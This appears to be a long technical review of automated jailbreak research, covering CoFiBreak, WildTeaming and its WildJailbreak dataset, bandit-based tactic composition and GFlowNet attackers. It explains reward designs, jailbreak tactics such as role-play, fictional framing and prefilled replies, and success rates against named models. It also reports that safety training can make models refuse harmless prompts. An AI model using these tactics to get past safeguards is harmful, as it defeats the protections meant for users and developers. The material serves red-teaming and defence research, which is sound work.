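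CoFiBreak trains an attacker with GRPO to write all the turns of a conversation in advance. The attacker receives one reward for success and two for variety.

A judge labels each turn with the tactics it uses, from a fixed list. A conversation gets a higher reward for tactics that are rare in its group. Ignoring a small correction, a conversation that uses one tactic throughout gets a reward of −ln(p̄), where p̄ is that tactic's share of the group's turns. If nine-tenths of the group's turns use one tactic and a tenth use another, a conversation that uses only the common tactic gets 0.11 and one that uses only the rare tactic gets 2.30.

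**Content.** Two prompts can use different tactics and still share a persona or an output format. The second reward therefore uses embedding distance, after a mathematical procedure called LEACE has removed the part of each embedding that identifies the request. This reward compares each conversation with the others in its group and with a store of earlier ones.

The attacker can earn either reward only in conversations that succeed above a set level, so that it can't collect them for varied failures. In a test on 30 requests, lowering that level to zero raised variety from 0.26 to 0.32 but reduced the share of requests broken on the first try from 67% to 41%. Removing the content reward cut variety to 0.18. Removing the tactics reward cut it only to 0.24 but lowered first-try success by nine percentage points, so a wider choice of tactics seems to have helped the attacker on this small sample.

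The main comparison is with SEMA, which Feng and colleagues trained for success alone. Both attackers trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, and each succeeded on 98.1% of HarmBench requests to that model within ten tries. CoFiBreak's variety score, measured after removing the request, was 0.36, compared with 0.20 for SEMA. To check the tactics separately, the team labelled successful attacks on three commercial models using a different list of tactics, with 397 entries. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tactics as SEMA.

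The wider range seems to help against models that the attacker never trained against. CoFiBreak succeeded on 52.8% of the HarmBench requests against Claude Opus 4.6 within ten tries, compared with 24.5% for SEMA and 40.9% for Crescendo, a method that writes each turn after reading the last reply. The paper's headline figure for Opus 4.6 is 71.0% on AdvBench, another list of requests, but this figure is less informative because the attacker trained on 80% of that list and was then tested on all of it. On GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better than CoFiBreak on AdvBench, succeeding on 26.9% of the requests compared with 20.0%.

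The models were also vulnerable to different tactics. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings, and Opus 4.6 to requests for step-by-step instructions. On each of the three commercial models, the ten most common tactics made up about half of the uses, so an attacker that focused only on one model's weakness would have missed much of what worked on another.

The tactics reward has the same limitation as Rainbow Teaming's grid. It rewards rare tactics from a list written before training, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the list can't incorporate new tactics as they emerge. If the attacker finds a tactic that isn't on the list, only the content reward can encourage it.

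## WildTeaming and the combination of collected tactics, from 2024

The grid in Rainbow Teaming and the tactics reward in CoFiBreak need a list of tactics that somebody wrote in advance. WildTeaming, from a team at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two other universities, gets its list from ordinary chatbot users. Many people try to talk a chatbot out of a refusal without a researcher asking them to. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes how the team extracted thousands of tactics from such conversations and had a language model combine them into new attacks.

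### Mining the chat logs

The team started with two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and worked through them in five steps:

1. Keep the single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged either the prompt or the reply.
2. Send each prompt to Tulu2-7B, an open model with light safety training, and keep the prompts that draw a harmful reply. Light training is enough to stop many plain requests, so the prompts that remain are likely to contain a tactic. There were 16,854 of them.
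3. Read about 200 of these prompts and define 35 tactics by hand. They include giving the model a persona, using code words, and hiding the request inside another task.
4. Have GPT-4 label all the prompts. For each one, it writes out the plain request, then lists the tactics and the passage where each occurs. It can use the 35 definitions or add new ones. This gave 105,438 instances.
5. Convert the definitions into embeddings and group the similar ones. The result was 5,688 clusters.

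The team grouped the tactics by definition rather than by name because tactics with very different names could have the same definition. Tactics that were not on the original list included adding a content warning, claiming that the people affected had consented, and presenting the harm as a joke.

The filters also exclude multi-turn attacks and any tactic that failed on Tulu2-7B, even if it would have worked on another model.

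User prompts contained an average of 6.3 tactics, compared with 4.6 for machine-written prompts from PAIR. Prompts in three public safety-training datasets averaged about two, so models trained on those datasets had probably seen few complicated jailbreaks. The total numbers of tactic clusters are harder to compare, because the team labelled 16,854 user prompts but only 400 from PAIR, in which it found 162 clusters.

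The count of 5,688 clusters is also rough. One cluster, named for role-playing a rule-breaking character, includes a definition about threatening the model, which is a different tactic. The separate counts for the two logs, 2,526 and 3,903, add up to 741 more than the combined count, so only about 13% of the clusters seem to occur in both. Either the two groups of users relied on different tactics, in which case a third log would add many more, or the clustering often put the same tactic in separate clusters.

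### Combining the tactics

To turn a plain request into an attack, WildTeaming picks a few tactics at random and gives their definitions to an attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, which rewrites the request using as many of them as it can. In the main experiments, the attacker received three random tactics and one fixed tactic, which was to supply the opening words of the target's reply. The team always included this tactic because PAIR's instructions also recommend it.

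Two classifiers then check the prompt before the target receives it. The first detects contradictions between two texts and discards prompts that no longer ask for the same thing as the original. The second, which the team trained to recognise harmful prompts, discards rewrites that are too mild to draw a harmful answer. In a test, it agreed with human labels on 81% of jailbreak-style prompts, so it must also discard some good attacks. After a rejection, the program draws new tactics and tries again.

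WildTeaming's attacker never sees the target's replies, and its behavior doesn't depend on which model is being tested. It writes each prompt independently of the others, which keeps it from settling into one line of attack. PAIR's attacker, by contrast, has to generate its own tactics and can use refusals to adjust its prompts.

### Counting distinct successes

To give a method credit for finding more than one working prompt, the team averages five success rates. Each method gets 30 tries at every request. Let S<sub>i</sub> be the share of requests for which it finds at least i distinct successful prompts, where two prompts are distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The score is

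(S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + S<sub>3</sub> + S<sub>4</sub> + S<sub>5</sub>) / 5

Suppose one method finds at least one successful prompt for 90% of requests, at least two for 80%, three for 70%, four for 60% and five for 50%. Its score is the average of these figures, 70%. Another method finds at least one for 95% of requests, at least two for 20%, and never three. Its score is (95 + 20)/5, or 23%, although it does better on the usual measure, the share of requests with at least one successful prompt.

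Multiplying the score by five gives the average number of distinct successes per request, counting at most five for each. For the two methods in the example, the averages are 3.5 and 1.15.

The team compared WildTeaming with PAIR on 159 plain requests from HarmBench, using Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker for both.

| Target | One success: WildTeaming | One success: PAIR | Five-attack score: WildTeaming | Five-attack score: PAIR |
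|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| Tulu2-DPO-7B | 96.9% | 95.0% | 87.8% | 62.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.1% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% | 88.7% | 65.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% |

On GPT-4 the two methods nearly tie for a single success, but WildTeaming finds an average of 3.0 distinct prompts per request and PAIR 2.2. The gap is widest on Vicuna-7B, at 28.6 points, and narrowest on GPT-3.5, at 4.6. (The paper's text gives the range as 4.6 to 25.6, which doesn't match its own table.)

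The size of the gap depends partly on the cut-off of 0.75. On Vicuna-7B, successful prompts for the same request had an average similarity of 0.72 with WildTeaming and 0.79 with PAIR, so the cut-off falls between the two averages. A higher cut-off would count more of PAIR's prompts as distinct and would probably narrow the gap. When prompts for all requests are pooled, the averages are almost identical (0.527 and 0.530) because a prompt's subject affects its embedding more than its tactic does.

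Counting tactics avoids that problem, but near-identical prompts can still get a high count. On Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming's successful prompts contained 55 different tactics, AutoDAN's contained 36 and PAIR's contained 27. AutoDAN's count was higher than PAIR's even though its prompts were near-copies of one another, with an average similarity of 0.97, because its long human-written templates pack many tactics into one prompt.

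Ai2 says WildTeaming finds up to 4.5 times as many unique successful attacks as earlier systems. On Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming's five-attack score is about 4.5 times AutoDAN's but only about 1.5 times PAIR's. PAIR is the more useful comparison because AutoDAN rarely found a second distinct prompt.

### What contributes to the gain

The team tested parts of the method on another 41 HarmBench requests with Vicuna-7B as the target.

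| Version | One success | Tries needed | Five-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.1% | 2.46 | 86.8% |
| Mild-prompt filter only | 95.1% | 2.62 | 85.9% |
| Off-topic filter only | 95.1% | 2.95 | 83.9% |
| No filters | 95.1% | 3.64 | 83.4% |
| Four random tactics, none fixed | 92.7% | 3.42 | 80.5% |
| PAIR | 97.6% | 4.10 | 56.1% |

The filters mostly reduce the number of queries. Without them, the five-attack score falls by only 3.4 points and is still far above PAIR's. There are so few requests that each one accounts for 2.4 points in the column for one success, so the small differences there are meaningless.

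Most of the gain comes from the random tactics. One random tactic per prompt, with no fixed tactic, scored 65.4%, and four scored 80.5%. Five or six did no better than four. The fixed tactic also helped, although using it in every prompt could have made the prompts more alike. It seems to raise the chance that each prompt works, so there are more successes to count.

### A training set with harmless look-alikes

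Since WildTeaming doesn't need to consult a target, it can produce attacks in bulk. The team used it to build WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts, each paired with a suitable response. There are four types:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak-style | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests in 13 categories of risk, and GPT-3.5 wrote refusals that explain the problem and suggest an alternative. WildTeaming then rewrote the requests, using two to seven tactics for each. Each rewritten request is paired with the refusal to its plain version, so a model trained on the data learns to respond to both in the same way.

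The plain harmless prompts, such as a question about how to exterminate pests in a house, only look dangerous. The jailbreak-style harmless prompts use the same tactics as the attacks but contain innocent requests. Without such examples, a model could learn to refuse any prompt that contains role-play or an elaborate backstory, including those from novelists and game designers, because every such prompt in its training would have been harmful.

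To test this, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and added different safety data each time. The full version used 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a separate collection of jailbreak templates that people shared online.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests answered | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | DAN attacks that worked | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
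|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The model trained on all four types of prompt refused 1.6% of them and was almost as hard to attack with WildJailbreak prompts. Training only on plain prompts gave little protection against jailbreaks, and a fifth of plain harmful requests still worked after training only on jailbreaks, so a developer needs both kinds of training data.

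The harmless examples also improved resistance to DAN attacks, which succeeded in 36.7% of attempts against the model trained only on harmful prompts and 14.0% against the model trained on all four types. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a mixture of all four types with at most 40,000 examples already lowered the rate to about 22%. A likely explanation is that a model trained only on harmful prompts learns to recognise WildTeaming's writing style, which the DAN templates don't share. If harmless prompts have the same style, the model has to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones by what they request.

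The 1.7% is the least informative figure in the table because the team built the test attacks with the same method as the training attacks and drew the tactics from the same 500 most common clusters, less than a tenth of the total. The 14.0% on DAN better indicates how the model would handle attacks from other sources. It is still a good result, since the model trained on earlier public datasets did worse on DAN even though its training data included DAN prompts.

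Protection varied by subject. In tests, the share of plain requests answered fell from 55% to zero for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but for cybercrime it fell from 77% to 17%.

General ability changed little. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. Its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.0% on school mathematics problems and from 45.0% to 42.4% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The paper calls the effect minimal, which seems fair, but it reports the small losses only in its appendix.

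Researchers still use WildJailbreak for both attack and defence. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) extracted tactics from it and applied them to requests from another dataset. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts to check whether a defence made models refuse too much.

### Too many combinations to try at random

WildTeaming can combine known tactics in new ways, but it draws only on tactics that users of two chat services had already tried. The team acknowledges this limit and adds that the finished prompts reflect the style of the models that wrote them and don't closely resemble what real users write.

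Another weakness is that WildTeaming draws tactics at random, so it is no more likely to pick a tactic that has just worked twenty times on a target. This matters little when about three tries break a typical request, as on Vicuna-7B, but it wastes many queries on a resistant model. There are also far too many combinations to try them all. With 13,000 tactics and 50,000 requests, there are about 4 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, and a run of 10,000 tries covers about one in 400 million of them.

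Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One, in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), replaced the random draw with a small neural network that learns which combinations to try. They used 50,500 plain requests and 13,311 tactics from the WildTeaming project. There are more than twice as many tactics as clusters, so many of the tactics must be variants of one another. The team put the number of combinations at over 8 trillion because they count each pair of tactics in both orders.

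Their method treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know the machines' payouts has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. Here each machine is a combination of a request and one or more tactics, and a payout is a successful attack. There are far too many combinations to try each one even once, so the program has to guess how well a combination will work from the results of similar ones.

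Each try has six steps:

1. The program draws 500 combinations at random.
2. It converts each request and tactic into an embedding and compresses that to ten numbers. A request with one tactic is then a list of 20 numbers.
3. The network reads each list and predicts how likely the combination is to succeed. The program also calculates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. For each combination, the program draws a random score from a bell curve centred on the prediction, wider if the prediction is uncertain. The combination with the highest score wins.
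5. The attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, writes a prompt from the winning combination. The target responds, and the judge, Llama Guard 2, records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.
6. The network updates its parameters to predict this result better. If the attack worked, the program never uses that exact combination again.

The ban in step 6 stops the program from collecting the same success repeatedly, so it has to find other combinations with similar embeddings to keep succeeding. The network has only 2,201 parameters when there is one tactic, so it can learn from a few thousand results. The network does not change the attacker model.

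### How bold the search is

The random scores in step 4 make the program explore. This technique is called Thompson sampling, and the width of the bell curve determines how often an unpromising combination gets a chance. Its variance is

σ² = λ Σ<sub>j</sub> g<sub>j</sub>² / U<sub>j</sub>

where g<sub>j</sub> is how much the prediction would change if parameter j changed slightly. U<sub>j</sub> starts at λ and grows by g<sub>j</sub>² after every try, so the variance shrinks for combinations that resemble those the program has already tried. The constant λ sets how fast. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ of earlier sections.)

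In the simplest case, with a single parameter and g always equal to 1, the variance after n tries is λ/(λ + n). After nine tries, it is 0.1 if λ = 1, but only about 0.001 if λ = 0.01. If the network then predicts 0.5 for one combination and 0.2 for another, the weaker combination gets the higher random score about a quarter of the time with λ = 1 and practically never with λ = 0.01.

Zymet and colleagues call λ = 1 the "subtle" setting. Their "aggressive" setting is λ = 0.1 on Mistral-7B and λ = 0.01 on two Llama models. They compared both settings with random combination, giving each method one tactic per prompt and 10,000 tries. The table shows the share of tries that worked and, in brackets, the number of different plain requests among the successes.

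| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

The method more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate in its aggressive setting and raised it by between a third and three-quarters in its subtle setting. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports the first result as true of the method in general.

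However, the subtle search succeeded on more requests. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive search had 4,500 successes, but they covered only 1,052 different requests, an average of more than four successes per request. The subtle search had about a third as many successes, but they covered 1,321 requests. Its successful prompts were also about as varied as those from random combination, with an average similarity of 0.265 compared with 0.262, while the aggressive search's average was 0.352.

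The aggressive search's successful prompts became more alike over time. Against Mistral-7B, their average similarity rose from 0.26 in the first 500 successes to 0.42 at the end, while the figure for the subtle search stayed near 0.27. This is a mild form of mode collapse, even though the attacker model never changed and the program could not reuse a successful combination of tactics.

Using more tactics per prompt reduced the problem. With three tactics on Mistral-7B, an aggressive search succeeded 5,414 times on 3,663 different requests, which was more requests than either setting reached with one tactic. Random combination did not benefit from the extra tactics, with 2,503 successes using three tactics and 2,521 using one.

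### What the network learned

The program chooses the plain request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by choosing easier requests, and much of the gain seems to have come from this. Against Mistral-7B, the aggressive search still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, nearly as many as random combination, while its requests became more and more alike. Zymet and colleagues take this to mean that the targets have defences against particular kinds of request but not particular kinds of tactic.

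Knowing which subjects a model handles badly is useful to a developer, but the requests that succeed most easily may also be the least harmful. On Llama-3-70B, 24% of the subtle search's successful requests concerned mental health and 15% medical misinformation, and the aggressive search concentrated even more on health. In one success printed in the paper, the target wrote that exercise can replace therapy. A developer would consider this bad advice far less serious than help with a serious crime. Llama Guard 2 scored every success as 1, so the network's score was no higher for more harmful ones.

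In the HarmBench experiment, the program must attack each of 400 given requests and can choose only the tactic. Zymet and colleagues trained an aggressive network for 10,000 tries on the WildTeaming data, froze it, and allowed it up to 150 attempts per request.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 52.5% | 21.5% |
| TAP | 62.5% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 97.6% | 67.2% |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 100.0% | 93.4% |

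The AutoDAN-Turbo system invents tactics by trial and error and stores the successful ones for reuse. Help Net Security points out that the figures for the other methods come from earlier publications, and that the 10,000 training tries were in addition to the 150 attempts.

The comparison also lacks a version that picks tactics at random. With 150 attempts, that version might do very well. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, it would break about 95% of requests, slightly more than the 93.4% on Llama-3-70B. Real requests differ in difficulty, so a random version would probably do worse on the hardest ones. The experiment shows that WildTeaming's tactics can break nearly every request given enough attempts, but not how much the learning contributed.

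Zymet and colleagues provide better evidence that the network learned something general. They ran networks trained on one target against another for 5,000 tries without further training.

| Target | Random | Subtle, trained on the other model | Aggressive, trained on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |

All four transferred networks beat random combination. On Llama-3-70B, the subtle network trained on Mistral-7B did better than the one trained on Llama-3-70B, which had a rate of 15.5%. That rate includes early tries, before the network had learned anything, whereas the transferred network was already trained. Attacks on Mistral-7B also succeeded more often, which would have provided more successes to learn from. A tester facing a resistant model could therefore train the network on an easier one first. The aggressive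 network's rate fell more in the transfer to Llama-3-70B, from 45.0% to 25.4%, so part of what it had learned applied only to Mistral-7B.

Zymet and colleagues embedded the requests and tactics with a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. When they replaced it with BERT, an older language model without that training, the network learned more slowly and succeeded less often. This fits the design, since the network can apply a success to other combinations only if similar requests and tactics have similar embeddings. Adding a layer to the network or drawing 1,000 or 1,500 candidates per try instead of 500 made no measurable difference.

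A run of 10,000 tries took 10 to 12 hours on several data-centre chips, or 70 to 120 hours of processor time in total. Random combination took about as long, because running the large models accounts for nearly all of the computation in both cases.

All three targets were open models from 2023 and 2024, and combining tactics at random already broke them fairly often. A network that starts with no knowledge needs some successes to learn from, and against a model that resists 999 tries in 1,000, it would get only about ten in a whole run. It also can't try a tactic that isn't in the pool. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the tactics that had worked on Llama-3-70B, they found nine families. Fictional framing, role-play and obfuscation made up 80% of the uses, and all three were among the tactics that the WildTeaming team had defined by hand in 2024.

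## Lee et al. and sampling attacks in proportion to their success, 2024 to 2025

WildTeaming gets its variety from a list of tactics that people had already tried. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker that works without such a list or a given request. It writes whole prompts token by token, choosing the subject as well as the wording. To keep it from settling on one prompt, they trained it to write every successful prompt some of the time, and the better ones more often, rather than to look for the prompt with the highest score.

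### Probability in proportion to reward

The idea comes from problems such as designing new molecules. A laboratory that tests candidates in large batches learns little from a batch of near-copies, so it needs a program that proposes many different good ones. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, for such problems. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward, so an object with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) applied the method to language models, where the pieces are tokens and the object is a text.

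For a test prompt x, Lee and colleagues define the reward as

R(x) = s(x)<sup>1/β</sup> × p<sub>ref</sub>(x)<sup>1/γ</sup>

Here s(x) is the judge's score for the probability that the target's reply is harmful, averaged over several replies. The program averages the logarithms of the scores, so one reply with a score near zero pulls the average down. The second term measures naturalness using p<sub>ref</sub>(x), the probability that the reference model gives to the prompt. β and γ are temperatures, and lowering either one gives its term more influence.

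Suppose only three prompts are possible, all equally natural, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows how often an ideal attacker would write each.

| | Scores 0.9 | Scores 0.8 | Scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% | almost 0% |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Pure maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0.1, the formula raises each score to the tenth power, so 0.9 becomes 0.349 and 0.8 becomes 0.107. At β = 0.01, even a small difference in score makes the best prompt far more likely to be sampled than the second best, so the attacker does almost the same thing as one that simply maximises the score.

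### The trajectory balance loss

To reach these proportions, the training program needs a measure of how far off the attacker is. Lee and colleagues use a loss from Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. For text it is

L(x) = (log Z + log p<sub>θ</sub>(x) − log R(x))<sup>2</sup>

p<sub>θ</sub>(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing the prompt, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Z stands for the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Dividing a reward by this sum gives the right probability, so the loss is zero when p<sub>θ</sub>(x) = R(x)/Z. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible prompt, so the program treats Z as one more number to learn.

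In the example with β = 1, the rewards add up to 1.8. Suppose the program has learned this value of Z and the attacker writes each prompt a third of the time. For the best prompt, the expression inside the brackets is ln(1.8 × 0.333/0.9), or −0.41. It is negative because the attacker writes this prompt too rarely, so training raises its probability. For the worst prompt, the expression is 1.79, and training lowers its probability. If the attacker instead writes the best prompt 90% of the time, the expression for that prompt is 0.59. Training then makes the prompt less likely even though it succeeds more often than any other, whereas training that only maximised reward would not.

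The name "flow" comes from an analogy with water, in which Z is the amount that enters a network of pipes and R(x) is the amount that should leave by outlet x. Earlier losses for GFlowNets checked the flow one junction at a time, so information about a reward travelled slowly back to the first steps of a long sequence. Trajectory balance checks a whole sequence at once. A model whose loss is zero on every complete sequence provably samples exactly in proportion to reward. No attacker reaches zero loss on every sequence in practice, because its training covers a tiny fraction of all prompts.

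This goal is similar to that of earlier training. Lee and colleagues note that, for sequences such as text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. The practical difference is which prompts the attacker can learn from. The usual algorithms learn from prompts that the current attacker has just written, so if it stops writing one kind of prompt, training cannot bring that kind back. The trajectory balance loss applies to any prompt, whichever version of the attacker wrote it, so the program can store a rare success and train on it again much later.

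### The first stage

The attacker in most of the experiments was GPT-2 small. The team first fine-tuned it on 3,003 toxic prompts from two public collections, so that it started out writing roughly the right kind of text. For each example in a training batch, the program then picks one of two sources at random:

- The attacker writes a new prompt, half the time with a randomly chosen sampling temperature, which makes unusual prompts more likely. The target replies several times, the judge scores the replies, and the program stores the prompt with its scores.
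- The program takes an old prompt and its scores from the store, which is called a replay buffer.

Either way, the program calculates the loss and adjusts the attacker and Z.

This produced varied and successful attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, which had weak safety training or none. The success rate dropped sharply on Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been safety-trained. The team suspects that successes on these models are too rare for the attacker to learn much from them.

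Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward is also a flawed goal when successes are rare. Suppose 1,000 prompts score 0.9, a million harmless ones score 0.01, and all are equally natural. At β = 1, the harmless prompts have a combined reward of 10,000 and the successful ones 900. An attacker that matched these proportions perfectly would succeed only about 8% of the time.

Lowering β to 0.1 would reduce the harmless prompts' share to almost nothing. But a low β also magnifies small differences between successful prompts, as in the table above. Lee and colleagues warn that it also draws the attacker towards odd strings that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. When they tried eleven values of β from 0.01 to 1, the first stage produced either successful prompts that were very similar or varied prompts that rarely worked.

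The naturalness term is hard to balance too. The team gives three grammatical prompts that all led to replies the judge rated harmful. The logarithms of their naturalness terms were −83, −88 and −26. The third prompt therefore had more than 10<sup>24</sup> times the reward of either of the others, mainly because it was short and used common words. An attacker that followed this reward closely would hardly ever write the first two.

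### Starting again from the successes

In the second stage, the program keeps the first-stage prompts whose judge score and naturalness both exceed fixed thresholds. It then discards the trained attacker and fine-tunes the copy from before the first stage to imitate those prompts. Every prompt above the thresholds counts equally, so the new attacker no longer learns to write prompts in proportion to their success. In the three-prompt example with a threshold of 0.5, fine-tuning would teach it to write each of the first two prompts half the time and never write the third.

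The finished attacker therefore doesn't sample in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet collects training material, so its failings as an attacker matter less as long as it finds many different successful attacks along the way.

The team compared the two-stage method with five other methods on Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and the team then tried the same prompts on ten other models. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful reply from Gemma-2b-it and from five of those ten models, averaged over five runs.

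| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Gemma-7b-it | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b | Llama-3-70b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.31% | 24.89% | 8.13% | 8.51% | 20.34% | 25.48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.94% | 1.22% | 0.17% | 0.81% | 2.08% | 6.26% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.57% | 14.74% | 5.15% | 6.20% | 13.21% | 43.64% |
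| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16% | 67.84% | 27.39% | 29.98% | 52.01% | 66.63% |

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, had the highest success rate on the model it trained against. But its prompts were nearly identical, and they failed on every other model except Mistral. The attacker with novelty rewards, the 2024 remedy for such repetition, found no successful prompts.

The first stage alone did worse on Gemma-2b-it than few-shot prompting. The second stage raised the success rate from 11.57% to 85.16%, and its prompts beat those of every other method on nine of the ten other models. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since the attacks worked on 52% of tries against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 30% against the 8-billion-parameter version.

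In a separate test, the team trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and tried its prompts on GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. On average, 65% of the prompts worked on GPT-4o, about the same as the 62.71% that worked on Llama 2.

### One judge and no fixed request

All of these success rates depend on an automatic judge. For the safety-trained targets it was Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, which was used both to compute the reward and to count successes. Lee and colleagues list their dependence on the classifier as a limitation. Their illustration of the method shows that a response can count as a success without being clearly harmful. The attacker asks, in garbled English, for an exciting plan involving a casino, and Llama 2 answers with steps such as gathering a team and doing reconnaissance. Llama Guard scores this answer 0.81, although the same steps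 would suit a film plot.

That may help explain the GPT-4o result. If many of the prompts ask for content that OpenAI and Meta both let their models provide but that Llama Guard flags, attacks would succeed at similar rates on the two models even though neither model's training had failed. Checking this would require human labels.

As in Rainbow Teaming, the attacker could choose its own requests, so the 85% success rate doesn't measure the chance of getting an answer to a particular request that Gemma-2b-it refuses. The team leaves rewriting a given request to future work. The models the team trained against were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

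### Time and the value of the search

Training against Llama-2-7b-chat took 5 days and 7 hours with REINFORCE and 4 days and 7 hours with the novelty-reward method. The GFlowNet stage took 1 day and 18 hours, and the second stage added 2 hours. The replay buffer probably explains part of the difference, since stored prompts already have scores and the program doesn't have to run the target or the judge on them again.

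The team also tested whether the first stage needs a GFlowNet by collecting prompts for the second stage with the novelty-reward method instead, again on Llama-2-7b-chat. The GFlowNet had supplied 9,021 prompts above the thresholds, but the novelty-reward method supplied none, so the second stage had nothing to imitate. The GFlowNet was clearly better here, but the test gives little evidence about the quality of what each search finds. To compare quality, the team would have needed successful prompts from both methods, for instance on Dolly-v2-7b, where the novelty-reward method did find some.

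Replacing GPT-2 small with a stronger attacker model, Llama-3.2-1B, raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 81.05% to 92.71%. The variety of the prompts, measured by their average cosine distance, rose only from 0.829 to 0.833, although Lee et al. call this gain significant.

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) sped up the first stage by spreading it over several chips. Some chips, the searchers, continuously write and score prompts, while one other chip trains the attacker on the shared store. The searchers use slightly outdated copies of the attacker, which would be a problem for many algorithms, but trajectory balance can learn from any prompt.

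| Attacker and target | Chips | Hours | Success rate | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on GPT-2, original | 1 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 on GPT-2, distributed | 4 | 1.7 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 on GPT-2, distributed | 64 | 2.9 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B on Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1 | 37.4 | 100.0% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B on Llama-3.1-8B, distributed | 8 | 5.7 | 98.1% | 0.35 |

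The Llama run finished 6.6 times faster but used more computation in total, about 46 chip-hours instead of 37. On GPT-2, the distributed attackers wrote clearly less varied prompts than the original did, even with 64 chips.

The first stage also failed in the original Llama run, but in the opposite way from the Gemma experiment. All of its prompts worked, but they were very similar, with a cosine distance of 0.32. The two-stage attacker built on the same model had a success rate about 7 points lower, but its prompts were more varied, with a cosine distance of 0.833.

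### Reusing stored prompts on a new target

With the two-stage method, a tester can reuse the prompts stored from the first search when a developer releases a new version of a model. The tester sends them to the new model, has the judge score the replies, keeps the prompts that now pass the thresholds, and repeats only the second stage. The prompts' naturalness scores can also be reused, because they don't depend on the target. On Llama 2 this would replace a search of nearly 42 hours with 2 hours of fine-tuning, plus the time to query the new model.

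Lee and colleagues tried this with the prompts stored from the search against Gemma-2b-it. They adapted the attacker to five other models, three from the Gemma family and two from the Llama family, and the adapted attacker's success rate was well above the unadapted one's. But the method can reveal only weaknesses that the old search came across, and the old target's replies had guided that search. A new model may well have weaknesses that an attacker would find only by training against it.

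### Safety tuning on the prompts

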